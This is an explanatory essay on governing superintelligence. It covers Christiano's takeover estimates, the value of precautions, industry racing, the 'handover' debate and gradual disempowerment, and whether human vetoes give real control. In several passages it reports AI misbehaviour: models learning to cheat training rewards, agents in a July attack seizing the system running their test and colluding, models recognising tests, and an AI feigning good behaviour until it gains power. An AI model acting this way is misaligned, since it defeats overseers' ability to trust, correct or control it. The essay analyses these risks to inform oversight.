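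The proposal allows for moral progress. If a twelfth-century king had been able to fix his values forever, they might have included support for serfdom, and people today may be making mistakes just as serious. Bostrom adds that the proposal gives people less reason to fight over who programs the machine, since it wouldn't automatically favor anyone's present opinions.

Idealised reflection reduces how much people today need to know about ethics, but they would still have to make difficult choices about whose wishes count, how far to idealise them, and what the machine should do if the idealised wishes conflict. This approach would also require at least as much engineering, because the machine would follow the instruction reliably only if developers had already solved much of the alignment problem.

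### What people can't leave until later

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the outcome depends on more than alignment. They reject the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that people will lose control for good if alignment fails and that the machines will solve the remaining problems if it succeeds. They call a development a "grand challenge" if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Their examples include new weapons, seizures of power, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

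Some of these challenges will arrive before any aligned superintelligence can help. Others have solutions that work only if people start early. An agreement to share power is one such solution, because whoever takes the lead may refuse to sign once they know they are ahead.

If the technology of the past century had arrived in ten years, and events had sped up to match, people would have had far less time to make decisions. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier decision. The same acceleration can be pictured as technology developing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

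MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers might help a great deal. A president with such advisers would be better off than Kennedy in the thought experiment, but would still have to read the advice, decide whether to trust it and persuade other people. This argument for preparing early is convincing if takeoff is fast, but in a slow takeoff people could leave more of the work until they understood the problems better.

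### How the influence could disappear

Competition could undo even well-chosen goals. Suppose, for illustration, that two groups of AI systems start with equal resources, and that the more scrupulous group grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 12 per cent. After a century, the less scrupulous group would have about six times the resources of the other. Over long periods, small advantages in growth could matter more than what the first designers wanted. One disadvantage of a slow takeoff with many competitors is that it would give this process the most time to work. An enforceable agreement between the competitors could stop it.

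Developers may also be unable to give a system the goals they choose. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He now expects it to "break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on an alternative, but he puts the alternative's chance of success closer to 10 per cent than 50. If he is right, it is too early to debate which values to give a superintelligence.

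Noah Smith goes further, claiming that a superintelligence would decide its own alignment. This conflicts with the argument for goal preservation, because a system free to choose its goals would normally keep the ones it had. Smith could be right if the first systems have confused or conflicting goals and have to sort them out. Even then, the result would depend partly on the goals they started with.

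These arguments cast doubt on people's ability to determine what happens after superintelligence exists, but the outcome could still depend on whether and when people decide to build it. The less able developers are to choose a machine's goals, the more those earlier decisions matter.

### Christiano's lectures

Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, speaking only for himself. He defines an AI takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and where even a president could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military.

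He said the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because people will not take the very fastest route. But he called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses, and gave no figure for that case. He stressed that no model exists for calculating such numbers.

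His reasons run from how companies train AI to how hard it would be to stop:

- Training rewards high scores. Models learn to cheat, and when developers penalise cheating, some learn to cheat more cleverly.
- The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July went through almost the same steps as a takeover would involve, and gained control of the OpenAI system that was running their test. The main differences were that they did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not try to take over completely.
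- AI is improving quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his example of a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI completed under 2 per cent of them acceptably a year ago and now completes around 40 per cent.
- Acceleration may continue. He now puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from one half two months earlier.
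- Switching the systems off would require many people to agree, and AI could disrupt their efforts to do so. Anyone who gave up AI while rivals kept it would also be in danger, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence for Christiano's view because it actually happened. It is much less certain that such an attack would lead to a takeover of the world. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, shares much of Christiano's concern but lists ways such an incident could end better. The AI might stop once it got its reward, for example, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage. The acceleration Christiano expects is also uncertain, because his main comparison is with AI's recent progress in mathematics, and he accepts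 that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power.

Christiano's estimates have changed quickly. On 9 September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the overall risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. In a podcast published on 16 November, he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 than to 1 per cent, and that there was perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence arriving within a year if nobody slowed down. He cited the new mathematical results and METR's findings at Anthropic. Both are relevant evidence, but a figure that can roughly double in ten weeks is too unstable for precise planning.

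### What a precaution is worth

The coin-flip estimate alone does not tell anyone how much their choices matter. For that, they also need to know the risk on a more careful course. A simple formula for the value of a precaution is

$$V = (p_0 - p_1)L - c$$

- $p_0$ is the chance of a takeover without the precaution.
- $p_1$ is the chance with it.
- $L$ is how bad a takeover would be.
- $c$ is the cost of the precaution, including any benefits of AI that it delays.

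In the table, a takeover counts as a loss of 100 units and the precaution as a loss of 4. Both figures are illustrative, as is every probability except the 50 per cent.

| View of the danger | Risk without the precaution | Risk with it | Gap in percentage points | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's coin flip, effective precaution | 50% (Christiano) | 20% (illustrative) | 30 | 26 |
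| Christiano's coin flip, weak precaution | 50% (Christiano) | 45% (illustrative) | 5 | 1 |
| Takeover unlikely | 5% (illustrative) | 2% (illustrative) | 3 | −1 |
| Takeover almost certain | 95% (illustrative) | 94% (illustrative) | 1 | −3 |

Someone who thinks a takeover is almost certain has less reason to take this precaution than someone who thinks it is unlikely, because the precaution would make less difference. The size of the loss matters too. If a takeover counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the precaution is worth taking in every row, since even a one-point gap reduces the expected loss by 10 units, more than the 4 units lost by taking the precaution.

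Subtracting Christiano's 15 per cent from his 50 per cent would not give the missing number. He gave the 15 per cent figure two months before the other, for a period of three years, and did not say that it described the same careful course. Nobody has measured the gap, though it is what people would most need to know to choose a policy.

### Would cleverer people choose better?

If so much depends on choosing well, people might try to get better at it before building superintelligence. One proposal is to enhance human intelligence. *Superintelligence* discusses doing this through genetic selection of embryos, and estimates that choosing the best of ten could add at most about 11.5 IQ points.

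This kind of enhancement is slow. A child born in 2027 would turn 25 in 2052, two years after the expert panel's median date for AGI. Enhancement could help only if AI progressed slowly or people held it back for decades.

Cleverer people might also build superintelligence sooner. Bostrom thought that enhancement would still help on balance, because controlling a superintelligence requires foresight, whereas researchers can make AI more capable largely by trial and error. This is plausible, but raising intelligence would not necessarily make people wiser. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) challenges the assumption that general intelligence is extraordinarily valuable. That assumption rests largely on the success of one species, and humans have used their intelligence to make nuclear weapons as well as vaccines.

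AI tools could improve decisions much sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest building tools that help people find out what is true, negotiate and get advice, and removing rules that needlessly keep governments from using them. They want these tools in wide use by the time an intelligence explosion is under way.

Forecasting may be the best place to start, because anyone can score a forecast once the date has passed. Forecasters recently underestimated both how well AI would do on tests and how much it would speed up research, so better forecasts could give governments earlier warning. Advice about values is much harder to check. A tool that gave subtly bad advice about what to want could persuade many people before anyone noticed, and if another AI system were used to check it, that system would need checking too.

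### Knowing better and racing anyway

Better understanding may not help if people already understand the danger but their incentives make them race anyway. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast and that the people building it agree. But no company wants to slow down first. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI released Astra, its leading model, even though the researchers who tested it had told the company that they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because the model recognised about half of the tests as tests.

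The objection holds for Grace's arms race, where both players can know every payoff and still do best by building, but not for her safety-or-suicide race, where good evidence about the danger and about each other's plans could persuade both to hold back. It would also help to know which of these games the companies are playing.

Tools for negotiation and verification could also directly help with coordination by showing each side whether the other was keeping its promises. But someone would have to want these tools, and a company that expects to win may prefer that nobody can check whether it is keeping its own promises.

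Christiano's proposal depends on both understanding and coordination. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, a thief could use its methods to get ahead. He thinks fixing security would take at least several months and possibly a year. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano admits few people share this view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Persuading people at those two companies might therefore achieve a good deal, though it would not bind their competitors.

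## Should people keep the final say once machines judge better?

If AI advisers consistently showed better judgment than people, we would have less and less reason to overrule them. In November 2026, AI companies and their critics argued publicly about whether people should one day let AI govern. Opponents call the view that people should do so "handoverism". The blogger Scott Alexander, who finds the view plausible, defends it in *Against Against Handover*. He thinks people should put their own interests first, but that putting aligned AI in control may serve those interests well. He rejects successionism, the view that AI should take over even if it kills people or overrides their interests.

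### Transfer, drift and delegation

Much of the disagreement came from using "handover" to mean different things. A handover can be a planned transfer of authority, or it can happen gradually, without a plan, as companies, officials and voters each let AI decide a little more. Delegation means giving AI a single task while keeping the power to set the goal and take the task back.

| | Planned transfer | Drift | Delegation |
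|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A constitution gives an AI the powers of a president | Most companies stop waiting for human approval | An AI drives a car |
| Who decides | A government, an electorate or a company | Nobody decides the overall result | The person who wants the task done |
| How people could reverse it | Only by a route that the transfer left open | Many actors would have to change course together | By no longer using the system |

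Delegating tasks to AI can add up to drift, in which people lose control without choosing to. A bank that lets AI approve loans has delegated one task. But if every bank does the same, and nobody can explain why some people get loans and others don't, AI is in effect setting the country's credit policy.

### What the companies and their critics said

Outsiders know about opinion inside AI companies mostly through hearsay. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a talk with an unnamed employee of a large AI company, who expected a benevolent AI to end up ruling everyone. It was "not my preferred outcome", he said, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. He was predicting a handover more than recommending one. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, writes that many people there regard handing control to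 a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, but one conversation and her general impressions can't show how common the view is.

On 25 November the news site Axios made a similar claim about Anthropic. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. They described a consensus "among some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. This is hearsay too, and "some employees" could be a small group.

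Mills also mentions an old Anthropic slide that came to light in a lawsuit and contains the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, an article that attacks the company's plans, co-founder Jared Kaplan put the phrase in brackets in a question about Anthropic's vision for a better world. The slide is firmer evidence than anonymous talk, but it's unclear from a few words in brackets whether Kaplan meant a plan, a description or a joke.

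Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reprinted. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that turning over governance to AI was "a terrible idea". He treated automating particular tasks as a separate question and called his view on it "mixed". He said that AI that designs cancer drugs could save many lives, for example, but that he might limit how independently AI builds its successors and slow some uses of AI so that workers have time to adapt.

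Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task answers the charge that he wants a planned transfer of control, and Mowshowitz confirms that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. The distinction is much less useful against drift, in which people lose control gradually by automating one task after another. Some of Amodei's earlier ideas are also hard to classify as either governing or doing a task. Mills points to a 2024 essay in which Amodei imagined an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though Amodei offered this only as one possible future and said that human values could guide the distribution.

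His rivals defended human control. Altman had said earlier in the month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In a longer extract in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he added that a better outcome was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

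Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him against the slogans, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*. The accusation is partly fair, because OpenAI is automating AI research much as Anthropic is. But five days after Amodei's post, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would make a real difference if anyone enforced them.

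All these companies have a commercial interest in how the public sees them. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public a week earlier, fell below their first-day price just as Amodei was replying. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft gain if customers see Anthropic as the company that wants machines in charge. All these companies' public statements are therefore weak evidence of what any of them would do when human control became expensive.

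### How drift could happen

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes how people could lose control without anyone intending it. He did so first in a Harvard lecture in October and then in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which OpenAI published with a note that the views are his own. The title refers to a belief he finds common in the industry, that people will inevitably lose their primacy over world affairs. He detests the idea but thinks people believe it for a reason. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends a similar argument from companies to states and culture. Together, the two accounts run roughly as follows:

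1. AI becomes able to run almost all of a company. It does the research, negotiates contracts, allocates capital and makes the goods.
2. It does this better than people who use AI as a tool, so waiting for their approval only slows the company down.
3. Owners and managers stop intervening. Companies that keep people in the loop lose business to those that don't.
4. People earn less of the economy's income, and companies have less reason to provide what people want.
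5. Governments get more of their revenue from AI-run companies and use AI for administration and defence. They then depend less on citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
6. AI creates more of the news, art and conversation that shape what people believe, so ideas can spread widely without being good for people.
7. Losses in one area weaken people's position in the others. Rich AI-run companies can lobby for laws that suit them, for instance, and persuasive AI can make those laws popular.

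People could drift out of power even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and no owner wanted that outcome. Each owner would face competitors who had stopped waiting for human approval, so solving the alignment problem for individual systems would not prevent the drift.

Kulveit and colleagues' most important point is that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, and not only because people vote and shop. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire, and a government that ruins its taxpayers loses its revenue. AI could remove that dependence while elections and markets still looked the same. Oil-rich countries are a partial parallel, since a government funded by oil can often ignore its citizens. But Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, so strong institutions can survive at least some reduction in a government's dependence on its citizens.

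The second step is the most doubtful, because people who use AI may remain better than AI alone. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball told his audience in October that those who hold the silent consensus would have predicted far more unemployment by now from systems as capable as today's. This counts against confident predictions of rapid displacement, but Ball was guessing at what others would have predicted. Employment is also a poor measure of control, because someone can keep a job for years while doing little more than approving what an AI proposes. Today's systems still need people for the most important decisions, even in AI research, so the competition Ball describes has hardly begun.

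### Where people could stop it

Drift is a chain of steps, so blocking one might be enough to stop it. Governments could start by legally requiring a person to approve certain decisions. British law already requires every company to have at least one human director. But it is much easier to enforce a signature than to make sure the signer has thought about the decision. The director of an AI-run company might approve a thousand contracts a day without reading them. To have any effect, the law would have to limit how much one person can approve, which would slow the company down and bring back the competitive disadvantage.

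A government could cancel that disadvantage with a tax, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing the revenue that AI generates. Suppose AI makes a product for 80 units, and keeping people involved adds 20. A tax of 20 on the fully automated company, or 25 per cent of its costs, would remove its advantage. If AI's costs then fall to 8 while people still cost 20, the tax needed is still 20, which is now 250 per cent of the automated company's costs. Foreign companies that paid no such tax could sell for 8 what domestic ones sold for 28. A tax in one country could therefore slow drift for a while, but it would need tariffs or an international agreement to keep working.

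If every citizen owned shares in the AI-run companies, step 4 would be much weaker, because people would still have income to spend and companies would still want to please them. But shareholders who can't understand a company's business can't direct it, and their shares are worth something only while a government protects their property. Alexander adds that even perfectly equal ownership of the economy would not determine who commands the army.

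Competition is also much weaker in some parts of life than in others. A car maker that decides slowly may go bankrupt, but a court has no competitors, and voters can keep human judges even if a machine would be faster. Drift is most likely in trade and war, where delay quickly leads to losses. Courts, schools and parliaments could resist it for longer, provided countries with slow institutions don't fall so far behind that they lose their independence.

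Ball hopes people will use AI to expand their own abilities and so stay in charge, but he admits this could fail. He told the Harvard audience that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

### The case for letting AI decide

Alexander's main argument is about competence. He takes the liberal view that a state exists to provide services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected the rubbish better than people, nobody would object on principle, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He imagines an election in which one candidate is a perfectly aligned AI that cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and agrees with you more than any human candidate does. He thinks many current politicians are very bad, and that another fifty years of decline at the recent rate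 would probably end in "dictatorship, civil war, or some form of annihilation", in which case people would die because a better ruler had been rejected.

Supporters of this reasoning often cite self-driving cars, according to Mills. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer, people should drive far less. Crashes per mile are easy to count, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer are better, so the comparison works for parts of government with similarly clear measures of success, such as detecting fraud or forecasting floods. It gets weaker as decisions depend more on values, since people disagree about questions such as what makes a tax fair. Some outcomes also can't be counted, such as the wars a government avoided.

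Alexander's second argument is harder to answer. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he fears that whoever commands an automated army could seize power. Dividing command among several officials only means that several people have to conspire. Voters could approve every order using private digital keys, but he thinks this is unlikely. He therefore suggests that the AI soldiers should be loyal to democracy itself and to no person or group. This would already be a handover to machines, because the soldiers' own understanding of democracy would be the final safeguard.

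The argument shows that an army can be under human command without being under the public's control. But Alexander's remedy gives great power to whoever trains the machine soldiers, because the trainer could teach them a hidden loyalty or an idea of democracy that suits the trainer. A narrower design would let the army refuse unconstitutional orders but never act without orders. Machines could then veto human orders but not govern people, though wrongly refusing an order during an invasion could be disastrous.

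He also describes an arrangement that would leave people more say. Each citizen would have an AI representative that would learn their political views, negotiate with everyone else's representatives and vote. The citizen could overrule it at any time. Amodei has proposed a milder use of AI, helping citizens find common ground, which he called an aid to human decisions. People could do less and less of the deciding in a range of arrangements between Amodei's proposal and AI representatives, and there is no obvious point in that range at which AI stops helping people govern and starts governing them.

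The remaining argument for a handover is that every alternative is worse. Mowshowitz dislikes handovers, but says no AI company has a workable plan for avoiding one. "The Plan is No Plan," he writes. In his view, the companies are improving alignment and monitoring bit by bit and hope to work out the rest later, perhaps with help from wiser AI. He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak of OpenAI to keep people in control by using AI systems to watch other AI systems. Barak expects people to lose control on the present course. His proposal needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

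Even if Mowshowitz is right about the companies, it doesn't follow that people should plan a handover. A planned handover goes well only if developers can build an AI that deserves the power and can tell that they have. If they can't, a handover is no more workable than the alternatives. Mowshowitz himself concludes that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and is less bad than one.

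### The case for keeping the final say

Amodei argues against government by AI on grounds of legitimacy. He writes that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions. He thinks people should not give up self-determination for such decisions even if the claim were true, and that this applies "word for word" to AI. Ball similarly argues that a citizen keeps the right to a say even when a neighbour has better judgement.

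The argument rules out a government that AI or a company imposes, but its implications are less clear if citizens freely vote to let AI govern, as in Alexander's election. A vote gives a ruler legitimacy, but usually only for a term, after which voters can choose someone else. If the transfer is permanent, one generation decides for all later ones. Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* accepts that people may hand particular decisions to machines, but objects to "a tiny group of technologists making that choice for everyone—permanently".

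The same article argues that Amodei doesn't live up to his principle, since nobody voted to build machines that replace human labour. In a February interview, he suggested that representative governments might eventually contribute to the document that sets out Claude's values, but said he would not do this yet "because the legislative process is so slow". That is hard to reconcile with his November claim that legitimacy should never give way to efficiency. In September he said that joint oversight by several democracies might take years to arrange, although he has written that very powerful AI could exist in 2027. Until that oversight is in place, his company would make many of the decisions he says belong to the public.

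Some people also value self-determination for its own sake. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his New York Times column, Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a button that would make China by far the strongest power on Earth. Pressing it would also make Americans richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and no need to work, but they would permanently lose control of their future. Klein compares this with the future that AI optimists promise. Anyone who would refuse to press the button apparently cares about more than wealth. Alexander would say that this reluctance comes from nationalism, with people wanting a leader of their own kind so that they can feel superior. Klein's choice of China leaves his example open to that reply, but someone could also refuse because a power that no longer needs them might stop being generous.

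Safety is a reason for people to keep the final say, even if they don't care who governs. A ruler who seldom makes mistakes but can't be corrected can do more harm than one who often makes mistakes but can be. Suppose that people get 20 of 100 important decisions wrong and reverse each mistake after ten years, which adds up to 200 years of bad policy. A machine gets only two wrong, but nobody can ever reverse them. After a century, those two mistakes also add up to 200 years of bad policy, and the total keeps growing.

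A good machine would correct many of its own mistakes, but it would be least likely to correct a mistake in its values, because by its own standards nothing would be wrong. People would therefore most need the power to overrule it when its values were mistaken.

An AI with a good record could still be dangerous. People can check its decisions on small matters and give it more authority as it succeeds, as they do with a new employee, but an AI with bad goals would have strong reason to behave well until it had enough power to pursue them. Today's leading models already recognise some tests, which makes their good behaviour during testing less informative. Even good goals might not make an AI safe, which is one reason OpenAI wants to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people.

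### A veto that nobody can use intelligently

Many plans for human control let a person refuse what the AI proposes. Whether this amounts to control depends on how well that person can tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose that 990 of an AI's 1,000 proposals are good and 10 are bad. A reviewer who can't tell them apart would block 99 good proposals for every bad one, and would soon learn to approve everything, so the veto would change nothing.

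A reviewer with some ability might recognise eight of the ten bad proposals but also wrongly reject 5 per cent of the good ones. She would then block about 50 good proposals to stop eight bad ones. Her review is worthwhile only if a bad proposal does more than about six times as much harm as a good one does good. An ordinary budget decision may not meet that standard, but starting a war or changing the constitution easily could. Requiring human approval only for rare, grave and irreversible decisions therefore makes more sense than requiring it for everything.

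People can also control something they don't understand if they can judge its results. Most voters couldn't run a central bank, but they can vote out a government when prices double. This kind of control works only if people can see the harm before it is irreversible, the AI has not falsified the facts, and there is something else to switch to. A second AI could check the first and replace it if needed. But if the two systems came from similar training, they might share the same faults. They might also work together in ways that their developers had not authorised, as hundreds of AI agents did in the July attack on Hugging Face.

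The alternative could also be people, if enough of them still know how to do the work. Palfrey (2026), in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, argues that democratic institutions have to keep people learning, deliberating and deciding. He also claims that AI recognises patterns but can't decide which questions are worth asking, which is a poor basis for his argument. Ball warns that such claims may not hold for future systems, and machines that solve famous mathematical problems already make them look doubtful. The case for keeping people in practice doesn't depend on that claim, because people who have gone thirty years without judging a court case or running a ministry could not take the work back at short notice, however much legal authority they kept.

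To keep that ability, a country would have to go on training judges, officers and engineers every year and give them real decisions to make, even where AI would decide better. It could limit the burden by reserving only some cases for people, or by having them decide a random sample without seeing the AI's answers. Comparing the two sets of answers would also show how much people's judgments and the AI's had diverged, though not which were right.
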